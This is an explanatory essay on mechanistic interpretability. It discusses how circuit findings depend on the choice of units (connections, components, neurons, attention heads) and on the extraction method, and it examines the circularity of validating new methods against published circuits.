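Someone who wants to explain a behaviour has to choose the units first, without the simple score that someone building a monitor can use to compare them. Two studies from 2026 measured how much the explanation depends on choices like this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the wording of the prompts within the same task and units, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) varied the units and kept the tasks the same.

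### Seventy-five circuits for one task

The main task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from fairly rare to very common, and from a mixed control set. The copying rule is always the same, so there is little reason to expect a different mechanism for each band.

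They extracted the circuits with ACDC, an automated method that goes through the connections between components and removes each one that barely affects the output. Five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), five sets of words and three independent samples of each set gave 75 circuits. To compare two circuits $A$ and $B$, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in either:

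$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 0.37 on average, and circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.39. Across the five models, changing the band lowered the overlap by 0.01 to 0.03, which is statistically reliable but very small. Most of the difference between circuits came from the extraction itself, but a researcher who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words might well take it as evidence that the model copies them in different ways.

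The researchers then tested the connections that appeared for only one band by adding them to a core of connections common to all five sets of words. In Pythia-1.4b, adding one band's own connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band's words and 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. So the connections that looked specific to rare words helped with the other words too.

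The common core contained nearly all of the induction mechanism. The connections found for only one band came largely from attention sinks and from heads with diffuse attention. In Pythia-1.4b, the strict core reached just 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, but a looser core containing every connection found for at least three of the five sets made up almost all of the difference. This is probably because the model has several routes that can replace each other. ACDC removes connections one at a time, so small differences in the words can determine which route remains.

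One result fits this account less well. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the more common words reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and included most of the connections in the common-word circuits. That is plausible, because the pattern mostly reversed in a second task, subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger.

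They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, they confirmed by ablation that copying depended on attention and lookup on MLPs. This time the circuits for copying and lookup overlapped by only 0.21, and connections specific to one did not help with the other.

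### Testing components or connections

In the same study, a circuit's score also depended heavily on whether the test kept whole components or individual connections. The usual test keeps the entire output of every component in the circuit, while a stricter test keeps only the connections that the circuit includes. The strict core in Pythia-1.4b scored 85 percentage points higher on the usual test than on the stricter one. A list of components can therefore look like a nearly complete explanation even if the circuit lacks most of the connections it needs.

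This supports one argument against the standard vocabulary. When researchers both state and test an explanation in terms of whole components, the test makes the explanation seem more accurate than it is. But a study of connections can also mislead by making one mechanism look like several. Neither test measures what happens inside a component, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether a head handles rare and common words through different features.

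### Components compared with neurons

Li and Subramani looked for circuits for the same tasks in two kinds of units, first using attention heads and whole MLPs, then using single MLP neurons. They tested five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit with a gradient method and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts.

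They then measured two properties. Consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after the researcher ablates the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for six tasks is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

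The two kinds of unit gave almost opposite results:

| | Heads and whole MLPs | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 percentage points | 29.4 percentage points |

A second scoring method gave the same contrast, with specificity gaps of 5.4 points for components and 26.8 for neurons. A researcher who uses components will find a stable circuit for addition, but ablating it will damage other tasks about as much as addition. The circuit found using neurons matters mainly for addition, but most of its members change from one sum to the next. In the model with the fewest neurons, a prompt's circuit contains about 23,000 neurons, so 3.9% of the circuit is about 900 neurons.

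Part of the result for components comes from counting a whole MLP as one unit. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is about 23. Only 26 of its components are MLPs, but MLPs made up more than 90% of the circuits in the Gemma models. Each circuit therefore probably contained most of the model's MLPs, and the model could do few tasks without them. In one Llama model, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLPs. So the study is stronger evidence against the MLP as a unit of explanation than against the attention head.

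The neuron circuits also leave out attention, so they can't capture a mechanism that lies in the attention heads, even though neurons are a finer unit. Ablating the neuron circuit for the name task didn't reduce accuracy on that task at all, presumably because it depends mostly on attention heads.

Learned features didn't combine the advantages of both. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

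Li and Subramani also consider the possibility that models reuse general-purpose machinery for many tasks. In that case the component circuits are accurate, and the mistake is to call one of them "the addition circuit". Studying heads and MLPs can also reveal task-specific components when they exist. When the researchers ablated only the components of the addition circuit that were absent from the comparison circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

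The choice of scoring method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. For components, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one method's circuits for two tasks overlapped by 0.56. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about a mechanism even if they used the same units and names.

### One head in Pythia and one head in Qwen

Heads can also differ as units between models. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which several heads share them. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage:

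| Task | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name task | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Repeated random text | 22 and 28 in the two larger models | 2 to 6 |
| Facts known to every model in the family | 50 to 135 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention design affects how concentrated a circuit is more than model size does. If so, a researcher who started with Qwen would be much more likely to believe that single heads carry out whole tasks, even though heads in both model families are named in the same way.

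But the counts aren't directly comparable. Venkatesh explains the concentration in Qwen by the fact that ablating one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it, which is seven heads in Qwen2.5-7B. Six ablations could then affect up to 42 heads, more than the 28 that the largest Pythia model needed for repeated text. For facts the difference remains large, since seven heads is far fewer than 50.

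The comparison also calls for caution because the two families had different training data and the fact prompts had different formats. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the very first layer, so it may do something that nearly every task needs. Venkatesh found that ablating random heads in the middle layers did no damage, but didn't test whether the first-layer head was specific to either task. For the smallest Qwen model, the paper's text gives eight ablations for facts, but its table gives one. Venkatesh acknowledges that a proper test would require training matched models with and without shared keys and values.

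The problem of what counts as a head is unlikely to go away. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that shared keys and values remain common in recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and that developers increasingly combine different kinds of attention in one model.

### What a circuit benchmark can represent

Automated circuit research usually begins with a graph of the whole model. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge means one component takes in what another has added to the residual stream. Pythia-160m has twelve heads and an MLP in each of its twelve layers. Together with the embedding and the final output, these give 11,467 edges. ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together.

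A graph like this can represent a mechanism spread over many whole heads, but the researcher has to define new nodes to represent half of a head or a direction that three heads share. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also allows other units, but this format is the usual starting point.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* collected six circuits whose parts researchers had already explained, to test whether an AI agent would reach the same explanations. Together the circuits contain 139 attention heads and four MLPs, which is fairly good evidence that circuit researchers state their results mostly in terms of heads. However, the paper included only circuits with an explicit description for each group of components, and such descriptions may be easier to write for heads because researchers can look at their attention patterns.

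### Checking new methods against old names

Researchers often validate a new method by checking whether it finds mechanisms that others have already found, which risks being circular. If the earlier researchers worked by ablating and naming heads, the new method succeeds by agreeing with them. It gets no credit for finding a mechanism they missed, and it may lose points for describing a known mechanism in different units.

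*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* provides an example. Its six-field records, called Manifestation Units, made results easier to look up in two image models, and the researchers also made one for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They report that a search for heads involved in the name task retrieved 30 heads, including five of "the 7 canonical" name-mover heads in layers 7 to 9. A random choice of 30 would include

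$$7\times\frac{30}{144}\approx1.5$$

of the seven on average, so the result is better than chance. The average over eight wordings of the search was less impressive, at 41%, or about 2.9 of the seven.

The reference list uses the name "name mover" loosely. Wang and colleagues called only three heads name movers, and one of those is in layer 10, so at most two of the seven heads can have had that name originally. The paper treats a larger group of heads from the circuit as if they all did the same thing.

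The descriptions in the records also depended on earlier findings. The researchers first described each head using 48 linguistic concepts, such as nouns, punctuation and capital letters. Of 16 heads with published functions, only three had descriptions that matched those functions. The researchers then replaced the 48 concepts with four from interpretability research: attention to the token that would complete a repeated pattern, to the indirect object, to the previous token, and to the current token. With these four, 13 of the 16 descriptions matched.

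The change was reasonable, because heads move information between positions and parts of speech describe that movement badly. But the new concepts are close to definitions of the functions that researchers had already named. A head with an unfamiliar function would have no suitable description, however important the head was.

The researchers also ran a causal test that didn't depend on the published names, and the results were much weaker. Patching the seven heads that ranked highest in the search restored 3.7% of the effect on the logit difference, compared with about 5% for seven random heads and 11.7% for the seven heads on the reference list. With 30 heads, the search did better than chance (40.9% against 23.3%), but none of the six fields, used alone, picked out heads with significantly more causal effect than random ones. The researchers describe their contribution as making heads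 easier to find, not as identifying causes. The heads on the reference list also account for little of the behaviour by themselves.

A published answer may also be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes a head in Pythia-160M, L2H6, that earlier researchers had called a previous token head. The AI agent's experiments didn't consistently support that name. In a follow-up check of 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. An agent graded against the published answer would have lost points for correctly rejecting the name.

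AI agents can also succeed by remembering the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could list the heads in the name circuit and their functions without running any experiments. Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of the experimental data with noise, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. To reduce the problem, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) includes a circuit from a paper published after the training cutoffs of the commercial models it tests.

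### Why researchers still need the known cases

Nobody has a complete list of the mechanisms in a language model, so researchers testing a new method on a real model have little to compare its results with except published circuits. A method that can't find induction heads probably has a fault. Recovering known heads is therefore a sensible minimum requirement, but it doesn't prove that the method can find everything else.

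There is also some independent evidence that the published groups of heads are real. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* introduces a test that ignores their names. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. The researchers exchanged the parts that decide where to look (QK) and the parts that decide what to copy (OV) separately, and defined the distance between two heads as

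$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where each JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much an exchange changes the predicted probabilities. They then scored each grouping on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means that heads tend to be closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. In the five circuits they tested, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups clearly reflect something about the model, though the low scores suggest that many of their boundaries are blurred. The test exchanges parts of single heads, so it can't show whether a different unit would give a better description.

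Researchers can avoid some of the circularity by building the answer into a small model, as with the copying rule and the memorised table. They then know which rule the model should follow, but they still need separate tests to find out how training divides the work among its parts. They can also check whether a new unit explains the success of older methods. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* cites work by Enyan and McCoy, who found that role–filler products can do this for several existing methods. Such a result would support the new unit without requiring it to reproduce a list of heads.

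### Nobody has counted the papers

Nobody appears to have published a count of papers by unit of analysis, either year by year or before and after the release of a tool such as TransformerLens. Such a count would make it easier to assess the claim that researchers favour convenient units. But the relevant papers are hard to identify. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" mostly returned papers about mechanistic explanations in medicine. The citation database Web of Science returned only 24 papers, because many relevant papers don't use the term.

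The closest available evidence is a review in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* of earlier studies that compared circuits across tasks, models or inputs. To the researchers' knowledge, all of those studies tested whole components instead of individual connections. This fits the claim that people state and test their results in the standard units, but the review covers one small area of research and doesn't show whether the practice has changed over time.

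Li and Subramani chose which units to compare, so their experiments show that the choice of unit has large consequences but can't show why most people who study circuits choose heads and MLPs. The gradient methods they used score all the neurons in a model together, so computing time is no longer a strong reason to avoid neurons. Habit, available tools and the difficulty of reading a list of 23,000 neurons are more likely reasons.

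Extracting the 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, or nearly ten hours each. This computing time may help explain why researchers often extract only one circuit for a task.
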